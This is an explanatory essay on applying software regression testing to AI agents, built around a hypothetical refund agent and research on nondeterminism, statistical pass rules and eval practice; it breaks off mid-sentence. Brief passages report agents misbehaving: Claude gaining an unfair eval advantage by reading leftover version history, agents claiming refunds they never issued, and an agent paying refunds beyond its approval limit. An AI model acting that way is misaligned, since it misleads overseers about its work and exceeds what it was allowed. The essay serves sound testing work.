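# Lessons from software regression testing for managing AI agent failures

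## Regression testing, and what is different about an AI agent

Regression testing means rerunning existing tests after a change to a piece of software, to find out whether the change broke something that worked before. Programmers call such a break a regression. The work is routine but expensive. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) cites estimates that maintenance can make up two thirds of the cost of software, and that regression testing can make up half of the cost of maintenance.

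AI agents also regress. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. Teams keep changing their agents, and a change that fixes one failure can cause another. Developers have begun to adopt regression testing methods from software engineering, but most of these were developed for programs that always give the same output for the same input, which an agent often doesn't.

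### A small program and its tests

Suppose a shop refunds any order up to 30 days after delivery. A programmer writes a function that receives the price and the number of days since delivery. It returns the full price if 30 days or fewer have passed, and zero otherwise.

A test case is one input together with the check that decides whether the result is acceptable. *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1996) defines a test as an identifier, an input and the output that the specification requires. One test case for the shop might be "last day", with price 80 and day 30 as the input and 80 as the expected output. Another might be "one day late", with price 80 and day 31 as the input and 0 as the expected output. The test suite is all the test cases that the programmers rerun after changes. The check is the grader (called an oracle in research on software testing),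 and here it only has to compare two numbers.

Some months later, a colleague tidying the code changes "30 or less" to "less than 30". Customers who ask on the last permitted day now get nothing. The last-day test case will catch this regression if somebody runs the suite. Continuous integration makes this automatic. Developers merge their changes often, and a server builds and tests the code each time. *Understanding and Improving Regression Test Selection in Continuous Integration* (Shi, Zhao and Marinov, 2019) used a service called Travis for its experiments. Travis starts every job on its own clean virtual machine, so files from an earlier job do not interfere unless the developers choose to save them.

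A failing test case does not always mean broken code. If the shop cuts the refund period to 14 days, the last-day test case will fail because it checks for a refund that the shop no longer owes. Rothermel and Harrold call such a test obsolete, and they point out that nobody can reuse tests without a way to recognize the obsolete ones. A test can also be flaky, which means that it can pass or fail on the same code. Suppose the function reads the date from the computer's clock instead of receiving a number of days. A test case that sets up an order "delivered 30 days ago" will nearly always pass, but it will fail if midnight falls between the set-up and the check. A developer who sees a flaky test fail has little reason to blame the latest change.

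### The parts of an agent

The shop might now hand its refund requests to an agent. The agent uses a language model, which the shop probably rents from a supplier and reaches over the internet. The prompt contains the written instructions, including the refund policy. The tools are functions that the model can call, for instance to look up an order or pay out a refund. The harness is the ordinary code that builds the prompts, runs the tools and handles the model's outputs. The agent's surroundings include the order database, the payment service, any websites the agent reads, and the customers.

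A trial is one run of the agent on one test case. The harness sends the prompt and the customer's message to the model, which produces either a tool call or a reply. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final reply or the harness reaches its limit on rounds. The trace is the full record of outputs, calls and results. AI developers say "eval" where software engineers say "test case" or "test suite". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

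Any of these parts can change, and the shop controls only some of the changes:

- The team changes its own code and prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to the company's coding agent in March and April 2026. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning. They shipped a caching change that should have cleared old reasoning once, after an idle hour, and that because of a bug went on clearing it at every turn. They also added a prompt line that limited the length of answers, and a broader set of evals later showed a 3% drop from it. The bug had passed code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and the prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing.
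- The supplier changes the model. Many teams upgrade by editing the model's identifier in their code and assume that the new version will do everything the old one did, a habit that *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) describes. It is a risky assumption: *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can raise average accuracy and still lose individual cases that used to work. Suppliers may also alter a model behind the same name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test on one day and failed one the next, and suspects a silent change in the supplier's infrastructure. (Ordinary variation between runs would look just the same, so one repeat cannot settle it.)
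- Tools and data change. A payment service renames a field, or somebody rewrites the help pages that the agent searches. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) puts major updates to the document collection on its list of events that should trigger a rerun of the regression suite, next to new models and new prompt templates.
- The users change. Customers bring requests that nobody wrote a test case for, and some of them learn which stories get a refund.

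### Controlled regression testing

A comparison of old and new versions is easy to interpret under a condition that Rothermel and Harrold, in their 1996 paper, called the "Controlled Regression Testing Assumption". Under this assumption, testers who run a test t on the old program P and then on the changed program P′ "hold all factors that might influence the output of P′", except its code, "constant with respect to their states when we tested P with t".

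Suppose that t is not obsolete and that P passed it. If P′ fails t, the output must have changed. Since nothing else varied, this can only happen if t runs new or modified code, or used to run code that has since been deleted. A new failure therefore points to the change. Software projects can skip tests that touch none of the changed code because those tests cannot reveal a new fault.

Rothermel and Harrold did not think the condition always holds. If a program is moved to a machine with less memory, tests may fail even though they run no changed line. Nondeterminism, dependence on time and interaction with the outside environment are also hard to control, "although not necessarily impossible". In a footnote, they worried that if testers cannot produce some behaviour deterministically, it is unclear how they can be sure of testing it at all. They suggested looking for ways to control such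 cases before giving up the assumption that the condition holds.

An agent has all of these problems, including randomness from sampling. A language model generates text in small units called tokens, and the software that runs it usually draws each token at random from the probabilities that the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect of randomness using three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. Each combination ran ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, for a total of 60,000 trials. With identical settings, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a combination's best and worst run. One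 agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average single attempt, but only 15.5% reliably across five attempts.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to floating-point rounding, parallel hardware and the way servers batch requests, and *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) also names batching as a cause. The runs usually diverged early, often within the first few percent of tokens, and the small differences then grew into different strategies.

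Agents behave inconsistently even when their tools behave consistently. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026), six models ran 19 office tasks ten times each, using ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. The order of tool calls was fairly stable (an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical), the arguments were less so (0.69), and the final texts matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and others of about that age, so the figures may not fit current ones. The more recent *ContractBench* (2026) controlled more of the set-up, with a virtual clock, seeded randomness, fixed model identifiers and temperature zero, and some tasks still came out differently across three runs. But eight tasks accounted for most of the variation, and the other 25 were close to deterministic. If that pattern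 is common, a team could treat much of its suite almost like ordinary software tests and run repeated trials only on the few cases that need them.

A language model used as a grader can add noise to the scores. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a model grade the same traces three times, and the scores of two agents varied with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. Complete reruns of agents built on the same two models varied about as much, with standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points.

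Model updates also break the assumption, because the supplier decides when they happen. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises teams to fix the model identifier, log it with every decision and replay a regression suite at every update. It also acknowledges that cloud models may change without notice, so fixing the identifier gives only partial control. Live tools are harder to control, because testers cannot restore a public website to an earlier state.

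Other parts of an agent do submit to control. The harness is ordinary code, and if a test feeds it recorded model outputs, it can behave as predictably as the refund function. The caching bug in Claude Code looks like a case for this kind of test: resume an idle session, take two turns, and inspect what the harness sends to the model. No model needs to run. (Anthropic's existing tests missed the bug all the same, partly because it arose only in stale sessions.)

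Developers can also freeze the agent's surroundings by using a copy of the database, a fixed clock and simulated tools. Anthropic recommends starting every trial from a clean environment, and reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal evals by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers still lack practical tools for controlling external dependencies and for replaying failures closely enough for regression testing. Freezing can also hide failures, because a test against a copy of a website will keep passing after the real website has changed.

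### A refund outside the policy

Suppose the shop's agent has the 30-day rule in its prompt, and any later refund needs a manager's approval. A customer writes on day 41, upset about an $80 speaker. Usually the agent declines and offers to ask a manager. In about one trial in ten, it pays the refund, although nobody has changed anything.

Researchers already test for failures much like this one. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of what can go wrong with an agent's stored memories, includes an agent that remembers full refunds for lost parcels and, against the return policy, extends them to customers who signed for their goods. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), one customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and another has left a note in a support ticket claiming, truthfully or not, that an employee promised a full refund.

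For the small program, a test case needed an identifier, a price, a number of days and an expected result. A regression test for the day-41 refund needs rather more:

- A starting state. This includes the order in a test database, a clock fixed at 41 days after delivery, the policy text, and a payment tool that moves no real money.
- A customer who answers back. Usually a second model plays this part from a script. The script stays hidden from the agent, as in the test cases that *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines.
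- A grader that looks at the refund records as well as the reply. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) warns of agents that claim to have issued a refund and never call the tool. The shop has to fear the reverse, a polite refusal with 80 dollars gone from the account. A promise of a refund in the reply should also count as a failure.
- A number of trials and a pass mark. If the agent fails one time in ten, a single trial will pass nine times in ten with nothing fixed. The chance that *n* independent trials all miss the failure is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five trials and drops below 5% only at 29.
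- A companion case in which the refund is due, say on day 12. An agent that refuses everybody would do perfectly on day 41. Anthropic gives the same advice in general form: test where a behaviour should occur and where it shouldn't.
- A note of the versions of the model, prompt, harness and tools, so that the team knows what a later result is being compared with.

There is disagreement about how closely the grader should follow the agent's steps. Yagubyan wants tests to check tool calls rather than wording, and found that conditions with a stable order of tool calls were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Anthropic considers it too rigid to require a particular sequence, because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not foresee. The dispute hardly matters for the day-41 order, because the grader can fail any run that results in a refund without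 approval, whatever steps the agent took.

Software engineers use four practices against regressions, and the shop could try each of them on its agent:

- They write a failing test for every bug and keep it in the suite after the fix, much as Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends for every production incident with an agent.
- They run only some of the test cases after a change (test selection), or put them in an order that brings failures to light early (test prioritization).
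- They plant small faults in copies of a program, which they call mutants, and count how many of the mutants make at least one test fail.
- They keep the suite itself in repair by fixing flaky tests and by updating or removing obsolete ones.

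## Three views of how far the software practice applies

The shop could copy all four practices for its refund agent, but people who build and study agents disagree about how much that would help. Anthropic and several industry researchers think the software practice carries over with some adaptation. Other researchers share the aims but want a statistical verdict instead of a single pass or fail. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers how to evaluate AI products, want a team to hold off on writing many tests until it has read what its agent has done.

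These positions overlap a good deal. Anthropic also tells teams to read traces, and Husain and Shankar also keep regression tests. The positions differ mostly on what to do first and how much a single result can prove.

### The practice carries over

According to Anthropic's guide to agent evals, a team without tests waits for users to complain, reproduces the problem by hand, fixes it and hopes that nothing else broke. The solution is the one programmers already use, which is to turn the failures that users report into test cases and rerun them all after each change.

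Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a good start for a test suite, because changes to an agent early in development tend to have large effects, which a small sample will show. Many teams put off starting because they think they need hundreds of tasks. A team with a live product can find its first tasks in the bug tracker and the support queue. Each task should be clear enough that two experts would independently agree on whether an attempt passed. It should also have a reference solution that passes all the graders, to prove that the task is possible.

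Anthropic separates capability evals from regression evals. Capability evals cover tasks that the agent still struggles with, so they should start with a low pass rate. Regression evals cover tasks that the agent already handles, so they should pass nearly 100% of the time, and a drop is a warning. Suppose the shop wants its agent to split a refund between two payment cards, and the agent succeeds in three trials out of ten. The task is a capability eval until the agent gets it right almost every time. It can then "graduate" to the regression suite, where rerunning it shows whether the agent can still do it.

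The card-splitting eval was written before the agent could pass it. Anthropic recommends doing this deliberately and calls it "eval-driven development". Two engineers can read the same specification and interpret an edge case differently, and writing the eval forces them to resolve the difference. Anthropic also builds some features based on guesses about what models will be able to do in a few months. When a new model arrives, running the existing evals shows which guesses were right.

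Programmers have long had a similar habit called test-driven development, in which they write a small test that fails, change the code until it passes, then tidy up. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services argue in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) that agent developers can adopt it along with the rest of the software toolkit. They object that most agent testing treats the agent as a black box and judges it from the user's side, which is expensive and gives little help in finding the cause of a failure. In their tests, the harness records a trace of what happens inside the agent, a mock replaces the model and returns replies written in advance, and assertions compare the trace with what should have happened.

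At the shop, a mock could request the day-41 refund, and the test would check that the harness holds back the payment until a manager approves. Such a test is as predictable as one for the refund function, but finding out how often the real model would request that refund requires running the model. Kohl and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence on test-driven development in ordinary software is mixed, with some studies finding better code and higher productivity and others finding little gain in productivity or even a loss.

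Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, tried the tests-first approach on real models. One coding agent turned a written specification of an agent's tools, policies and decisions into tests. A second coding agent edited the prompt until all the visible tests passed, while other tests stayed hidden for a final check. Rehan did this for four agents, including one for customer support and one for expense claims, with three runs each. Then the specifications changed, for instance to add a new tool or a stricter policy, and the second coding agent had to update the old prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the model used in every role.

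For the original specifications, 11 of 12 runs succeeded, and the resulting agents passed 97% of the hidden tests. The updates were harder, with 7 of 12 runs succeeding and 78% of the hidden tests passed. Rehan also checked whether the updated agents kept the old behaviour they were meant to keep, using tests that the prompt-editing agent had not seen during the update. The updated agents passed 97% of these tests. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that every prompt edit breaks something else, but the figure covers only the seven successful updates.

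### The verdict has to be statistical

Suppose the shop's regression suite grows to 200 test cases, and the agent passes each of them 98% of the time. If the cases are independent, the chance that all 200 pass in one run is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. An average run has four failures, usually in different cases each time, even though nothing has regressed. If the shop's server blocked every change with a failing test, it would block about 98 out of 100 harmless changes. For the whole suite to pass 95% of the time, each case would have to fail no more than about once in 3,900 trials.

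(Real cases are not quite independent. If the order database is slow one afternoon, every case that uses it may fail together. This makes clean runs somewhat more common than 1.8% and bad runs worse.)

Rerunning each failed case and accepting a pass on the second attempt would make about 92% of runs clean, but it would also hide regressions that customers would notice. A case whose pass rate had slipped from 98% to 80% would still get through 96% of the time. Counting failures over the whole suite would also tend to miss a regression in a single case. If one case's pass rate drops from 98% to 50%, the expected number of failures rises from 4 to about 4.5, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 2 in either direction.

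Randomness may also explain some of Rehan's unsuccessful runs. Where the logs survived, these runs had passed all but one or two of their visible tests (52 of 53 and 44 of 46, for example). Rehan blames conflicting tests and a limited number of attempts. But if each of 50 tests passes 98% of the time, only 36% of full runs will pass every test, even if the prompt cannot be improved. Rehan agrees that a single pass or fail is not enough to judge an agent, and recommends repeated runs, which the experiment did not include.

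Anthropic's guide points out that an agent with a 75% success rate will pass three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. A regression suite that passes "nearly 100%" can also have a few stray failures. But the guide gives no rule for deciding when a fall in the pass rate is real rather than chance. Huo and colleagues think the difficulty comes from what "correct" means for an agent, which they call "distributional rather than point-valued". A tester then has to judge how often the agent behaves acceptably, and one run gives little evidence of that.

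*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a rule with three outcomes: pass, fail and inconclusive. The team sets a threshold pass rate, runs the agent several times on a test case and calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of true pass rates that fit the results. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive and the team needs more trials.

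In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85% and an agent passes 90% of its trials. The confidence interval starts at about 79% after 50 trials and about 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. Its lower end rises above 85% only after 200 trials. An ordinary test runner would have recorded a pass or a fail after the first trial.

To compare an old version of an agent with a new one, Bhardwaj defines a regression as a fall in the probability of passing by more than a chosen margin:

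p(new) < p(old) − δ

The test reports a failure when the difference is statistically significant and the observed drop is at least δ. The minimum of δ stops a team from blocking a release over a drop that is real but too small to matter. The test reports a pass when the difference is not significant and there were enough trials that a drop of size δ would probably have shown up. Any other result is inconclusive.

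*AgentAssay* also gives a formula for the number of trials. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real change, each version needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

trials, where p and q are the two pass rates. A fall from 90% to 80% takes 215 trials of each version. A change from 50% to 80% takes only 40, which supports Anthropic's claim that a few dozen tasks are enough for a young agent. A fall from 90% to 87% takes more than 1,900. The prompt line that Anthropic removed from Claude Code had cost about 3% on one eval, so a starter suite of 20 to 50 tasks would have had little chance of showing it.

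The formula covers only the test of significance, but Bhardwaj's second condition requires the observed fall to be at least δ. If the true fall is exactly δ, the observed fall will be smaller than δ about half the time, however many trials are run, and the rule will then not report a failure. The paper's theorem states that the rule will catch such a regression 90% of the time, but the proof overlooks the second condition. A team that wants to catch falls of 10 points should therefore set δ lower, perhaps at 5.

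The larger objection is cost. Bhardwaj estimates that a single regression check with 50 test cases and 100 trials of each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 for a complex run of a frontier model. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives twice as many trials. Much of *AgentAssay* covers ways to reduce this cost.

Teams can also gather evidence by pooling related test cases into slices, which are groups of cases whose results they judge together. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) argue that slices are the right unit for regression tests of language models, and that a test should fail only when a slice's score falls by more than a threshold. They had five GPT-3.5 models label online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts, and treated each pair of models as a possible update.

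Across these updates, 10.9% of the individual labels went from right to wrong. Even when an update improved overall accuracy, it lost at least one correct label 87.9% of the time. Random variation does not seem to be the main reason. Ma and colleagues ran the same inputs 20 times, and in 63.8% of the regressions the models' answers did not vary. Repeated trials would therefore have confirmed many of these losses as real. A developer who treated every loss as a bug to fix could rarely finish a model update.

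The overall score has the opposite weakness, since it can rise while results on one kind of case get worse. In a set of discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. Insults about someone's code accounted for 21.6% of the toxic discussions but 33.3% of the regressions among them. Total accuracy would not show these patterns, which a moderator would want to know about.

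These were small classification experiments on models from 2022 and 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The slices were also small. The one about insults to code contained only 16 discussions, so a single changed label would move its score by 6 points. But the reasoning does not depend on the old models, and *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) applies it to coding agents.

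Slices work poorly for actions the agent must never take. If the shop puts 20 late refunds in one slice and sets the pass mark at 90%, the agent can pay out the day-41 refund every time and still pass, as long as it handles the other 19 correctly. The day-41 refund therefore needs its own pass-or-fail result. Rehan suggests ten runs with a 90% pass mark for ordinary cases, and 50 runs without a failure for cases involving personal data or identity checks. An agent that fails one time in 20 still has about an 8% chance of passing the 50-run test.

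### Reading what the agent did comes first

Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no" to the question in their title, *Should I practice eval-driven development?* They recommend writing evaluators (their word for automated graders) for "errors you discover, not errors you imagine." They argue that ordinary software fails in predictable ways, while a language model can fail in endlessly many, so a team cannot know in advance what will break. A team that writes its evaluators first has to guess, and it may get stuck on what to measure or spend weeks improving a score that makes no difference to users.

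They want teams to begin with error analysis, which Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals* (2026), a long collection of questions and answers, describes in detail:

- Collect about 100 varied traces, from real users if possible.
- Have one person who knows the users well read at least 30 of them and write free-form notes on whatever went wrong. It is best to note the first failure in each trace, because later ones often follow from it.
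- Group the notes into kinds of failure and count them. A language model can suggest groups and look for similar cases, but a person has to check its suggestions.
- Keep reading until new traces stop turning up new kinds of failure.

The team should repeat this every two to four weeks, and after big changes or incidents. It takes a lot of reading, and Husain and Shankar spent 60 to 80% of development time on their own projects doing error analysis and evaluation.

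Their second reason for reading first is that people change their minds about what counts as good once they see real outputs. They call this criteria drift. In one of their examples, which would fit the shop well, a support agent hands refund requests to a human, as the policy requires. The team notices how frustrating customers find the process only after reading several conversations. A grader written from the policy would have passed all of those conversations.

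Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints for which the team already knows exactly what success looks like. If the agent must never mention competitors, for example, the team may write an evaluator for that rule early. In every case, the team should ask whether the failure is serious enough to justify the work of testing for it. A few lines of code can check whether the agent paid a refund. A language model that grades tone needs 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure, and somebody has to maintain it. Many failures need neither kind of check, because the team never told the agent what it wanted and a clearer prompt fixes the problem.

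The contrast with ordinary software is less sharp than they suggest. Programmers don't foresee most of their bugs either, which is why they write a test after each one. The caching bug in Claude Code was a fault in ordinary code, and Anthropic's tests missed it. Reading a sample of traces can also miss rare failures. If an agent does something terrible once in 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 100 traces will miss it about 90% of the time. Husain and Shankar recommend searching for rare failures using signals such as retries or unusually long traces, but this works best when a team already has some idea what to look for.

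Their advice is based on experience with clients and students, and they call it "sharp opinions" about what works in most cases. Nobody in this debate has compared teams that read first with teams that write evals first.

### Failures already seen and abilities still planned

Husain and Shankar agree with Anthropic that confirmed past failures, such as the day-41 refund, belong in a test suite that runs after changes. *AI Evals* recommends a small, carefully chosen set for continuous integration, often 100 examples or more, that includes tests for past bugs. Anthropic does not take an eval score at face value until someone has read some of the traces.

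For abilities the agent doesn't have yet, Anthropic wants evals written before the work begins, while Husain and Shankar would usually wait. But an eval for a planned ability only has to recognise success, not predict how the agent will fail, and Husain and Shankar allow early evaluators when success is clear. Anthropic, for its part, wants only tasks on which two experts would agree. If the shop plans to offer exchanges, both sides should therefore accept an early check that the new item is on its way and no money has moved. They would differ over a test of whether the agent "handles an angry customer well". Anthropic would have the team write down what that means and revise it later. Husain and Shankar would read some angry conversations first, because they expect the team's first definition to be wrong.

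Rehan's experiment supports the early approach only for behaviour that a team can specify. When the specification was vague, the test-writing agent sometimes produced tests that contradicted each other, and fixing one broke another. Rehan also concedes that a requirement such as "be empathetic" is hard to specify precisely. The hidden tests came from the same specification as the visible ones, so they could not reveal needs that the specification's author had not anticipated, which are Husain and Shankar's main worry.

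The Claude Code episode gives some support to each side. Anthropic says that users' feedback and posted examples made it possible to find the problems, which its own evals did not reproduce at first. That favours looking at real use. Yet Anthropic could not easily tell the early complaints from normal variation in feedback, partly because the three changes had reached different groups of users at different times. Statistics and slices are meant for this kind of problem. Anthropic's remedy was to test more, running a broad suite of evals for each model at every change to the system prompt, and to roll out changes more slowly.

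### What the views leave open

Four practical questions divide the three positions.

The three views differ first on whether a failure stays fixed once it has a test. If the bug in the refund function returns, the same input will trigger it, but an agent may pass the day-41 case and still pay out on day 43 because a customer told a sadder story. Anthropic expects a growing collection of past failures to protect against regressions. Bhardwaj would trust a test only after enough trials, and Husain and Shankar would first ask whether the failure was worth a permanent test.

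Choosing which tests to run becomes more urgent when each test needs many trials, because running 200 cases 200 times each after every edit is impractical. Programmers can often see which tests use a changed line of code. But a new sentence in an agent's prompt is part of the input to every trial, so it's not obvious which cases the team could safely skip.

A team also has to judge whether its test suite is adequate. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for agents and report that developers rely on project-specific judgements instead. Husain and Shankar stop reading traces when new ones show no new kinds of failure. Rehan and Bhardwaj would plant faults in the agent and check whether the tests detect them.

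Teams maintaining a test suite have to decide what to do with a test that always passes. Anthropic wants a regression suite to pass almost every time. Husain and Shankar suspect that a team with a 100% pass rate is not challenging its agent enough, and think that 70% may be more meaningful. Anthropic would expect a figure like that from its capability evals, so the two sides are partly talking about different tests. But they still disagree about old cases. Husain and Shankar would run a cheap code check on every change even if it never fails, but once everything passes they would run an expensive model-based grader less often or retire it. They would keep running the grader before each release only where a failure would be very harmful, for example if a legal assistant could disclose confidential information.

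## Does a test for every bug stop failures from returning?

Writing a test for every bug should protect an ordinary program better than an agent. But even for ordinary software, nobody seems to have measured how well these tests keep old bugs from returning, though researchers have counted how often fixes go wrong and how often they come with tests.

### The steps and what they prove

Suppose a customer complains that the shop refused a refund on day 30, after the colleague changed "30 or less" to "less than 30". A programmer who follows the convention goes through five steps:

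1. Reproduce the bug. The programmer calls the refund function with price 80 and day 30, and gets 0. This shows that the complaint describes a real fault and that these inputs trigger it.
2. Write a test that fails. The test case expects 80, and the programmer runs it before touching the function. The failure shows that the test can detect this bug. If the programmer had typed day 29 by mistake, the test would pass on the broken code and give the mistake away.
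3. Fix the code, which proves nothing yet.
4. See the test pass. Only the code changed between the two runs, so the fix must have made the difference. The programmer also runs the rest of the suite to see whether the fix broke anything else that the tests cover.
5. Keep the test. If somebody makes the same mistake next year, the test will fail again.

The order of the steps comes from test-driven development, which the programmer Kent Beck popularised around 2000. The failing test there usually describes a new feature, whereas a test for a bug describes what the program should already have done. Rerunning old tests is an older practice, and Rothermel and Harrold were already studying how to make it more efficient in the 1990s. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, follows the same convention. Anthropic explains that a solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without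 breaking the existing ones.

The developers of the database engine SQLite apply the convention strictly. According to *How SQLite Is Tested*, they don't consider a reported bug fixed until they have added test cases that would expose it. This rule has produced thousands of new tests over the years, but they don't rely on it alone. The project has 590 times as much test code as library code, and one program generates about 500 million strange inputs a day to find bugs that nobody has reported. When an input exposes a bug, the developers add it to a collection that they rerun with the ordinary tests.

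Even under SQLite's rule, a test checks only the inputs that somebody put in it. Suppose the programmer fixes the refund function by changing "less than 30" to "less than 32". The day-30 test passes, but customers can now get a refund one day late. *Evolutionary Conflict Checking* (2020) describes two criteria that earlier researchers proposed for judging a fix. Coverage is the extent to which the fix handles all the inputs that trigger the bug, and disruption is the number of regressions developers find when they rerun the suite. The day-30 test checks coverage for only one input. The shop's "one day late" test would catch the disruption, but only because somebody had already thought of day 31.

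Developers often discover the other inputs one at a time. *Back to the Future!* (2023), a study of the Defects4J collection of real Java bugs, describes a function that turns text into numbers and has many edge cases. Whenever a new one came up, the developers added another check to the same test.

### Fixes that fail, and fixes without tests

Fixes go wrong often enough to justify some ceremony. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined fixes for bugs that had surfaced after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, the figure was 39%. These bugs depend on the timing of tasks that run at the same time, so they tend to appear in some runs and not in others, which makes them the closest thing in ordinary software to an agent's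 occasional failure. (They are also hard to reason about, so their intermittence may not be the main reason for the bad fixes.)

Researchers can also estimate how often fixes fail by counting bug reports that developers closed and later reopened. *Revisiting reopened bugs in open source software systems* (Tagra, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 589 projects, where developers reopened 25,376 bugs, about 6% of the total, and closed another 388,404 for good. The main reason for reopening was a faulty patch, but in a sample of 370 reopened bugs, developers had reopened 24% for bookkeeping, such as correcting a field in the report. The count also misses bugs that returned under a new report, so the true rate of failed fixes could be higher or lower than 6%.

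Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened*, asked 358 Microsoft employees why Windows bugs are reopened. The largest group of answers concerned bugs that were hard to reproduce. A developer tries once, sees nothing wrong and closes the report, and then the bug is reported again with better instructions. One employee described fixing a problem that looked like the one a customer had reported, but "it turns out we saw something different." Bugs that customers found were a third more likely to be reopened than the average bug in Windows Vista, and an eighth more likely in Windows 7. Microsoft did not let the researchers publish the actual rate.

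Bugs that developers had closed as fixed came back mostly as regressions. Sometimes a merge of two versions of the code had overwritten a good fix. Rerunning the test for the original bug would catch this, because the same input triggers the same fault. In other cases the developer had missed a corner case, and the test written for the original report would still pass.

A test for every old bug doesn't prevent new ones either. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 12.2% of 97,347 changes to the Firefox browser between May 2019 and January 2025 introduced a new bug. All the changes had gone through the project's usual quality checks, which include regression tests and code review. The true share is probably higher, because some bugs are never found and developers don't always trace the others to the change that caused them.

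Most projects are much less strict than SQLite about adding tests. *The Co-Evolution of Test Maintenance and Code Maintenance* (Levin and Yehudai, 2017) analysed more than 240,000 commits (saved sets of changes) in 61 open-source Java projects. In half of the projects, fewer than 24.7% of the bug-fixing commits added, changed or removed any test. Commits that added features or improved the design changed tests more often. Some of the bugs fixed without a test change may still have a test, either because an existing test caught the bug or because the developer added one in a separate commit. The automatic method that sorted the commits by purpose was also only about 76% accurate.

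Newer figures look better, but they don't measure how many bug fixes include a test. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) studied 114,134 pull requests (proposed changes that may contain several commits) from 391 Java projects. About 60% of them changed test code, whether or not a coding agent had taken part. The pull requests include new features and every other kind of change, so this figure doesn't show that developers now add tests to more of their bug fixes. When developers do change tests during a fix, they usually add a test or check for the bug. In a sample of 300 test changes from Defects4J, *Back to the Future!* found that 63% added a new test to reproduce the bug and 14% added a new check to an existing test. But Defects4J only includes bugs that some test exposes, so it can't be used to estimate how many fixes have no test at all.

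None of these studies isolates the effect of the convention on recurrence, and no other study seems to have done so. A researcher would have to compare bugs whose fixes came with a test against similar bugs whose fixes did not, and see which returned more often. This is difficult because developers may write tests mainly for the bugs they understand best, which would have stayed fixed anyway. A kept test also catches a returning bug before release, so nobody reports it and the recurrence never enters the data. Levin and Yehudai found that projects with more bug-fixing commits had fewer tests, other things being equal. Good tests might prevent bugs, or some third factor might explain both, and they write that the question of causation "remains open".

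For a program like the refund function, the lack of a study matters less than it might seem, because a kept test is certain to catch the same fault if it returns. Nobody knows how many bugs return in that exact form and how many return through a nearby corner case. With an agent, a test can miss even the exact failure it was written to catch.

### A refund that goes wrong one time in five

Suppose the agent grants a refund in 20% of trials that use the story of the customer who asked for a refund for the speaker on day 41. That is twice its usual rate for late requests.

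Even reproducing the failure can take several trials, because each trial has an 80% chance of going well. Three trials will all go well about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). A developer who stops after three successes will close the report as not reproducible, as many developers did with Windows bugs.

Seeing the test fail is still useful because it shows that the grader can detect the bad refund. But the test should not fail every time. According to Anthropic, when a current model fails every one of many trials on a task, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable agent.

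The team now adds a line to the prompt: "Never refund an order after 30 days without a manager's approval, whatever the reason." It runs the test case once, and the agent passes. The agent would have passed 80% of the time without the fix, so the team has learned very little. If the team thought there was a 50% chance that the new line had fixed the problem completely, one pass should raise that to only 56%.

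For the one-in-ten failure, the chance of *n* passes in a row with nothing fixed was 0.9ⁿ. Here it is 0.8ⁿ, which is 5.5% after 13 trials and 4.4% after 14, so the team needs 14 passes in a row to get below 5%. Rarer failures need many more:

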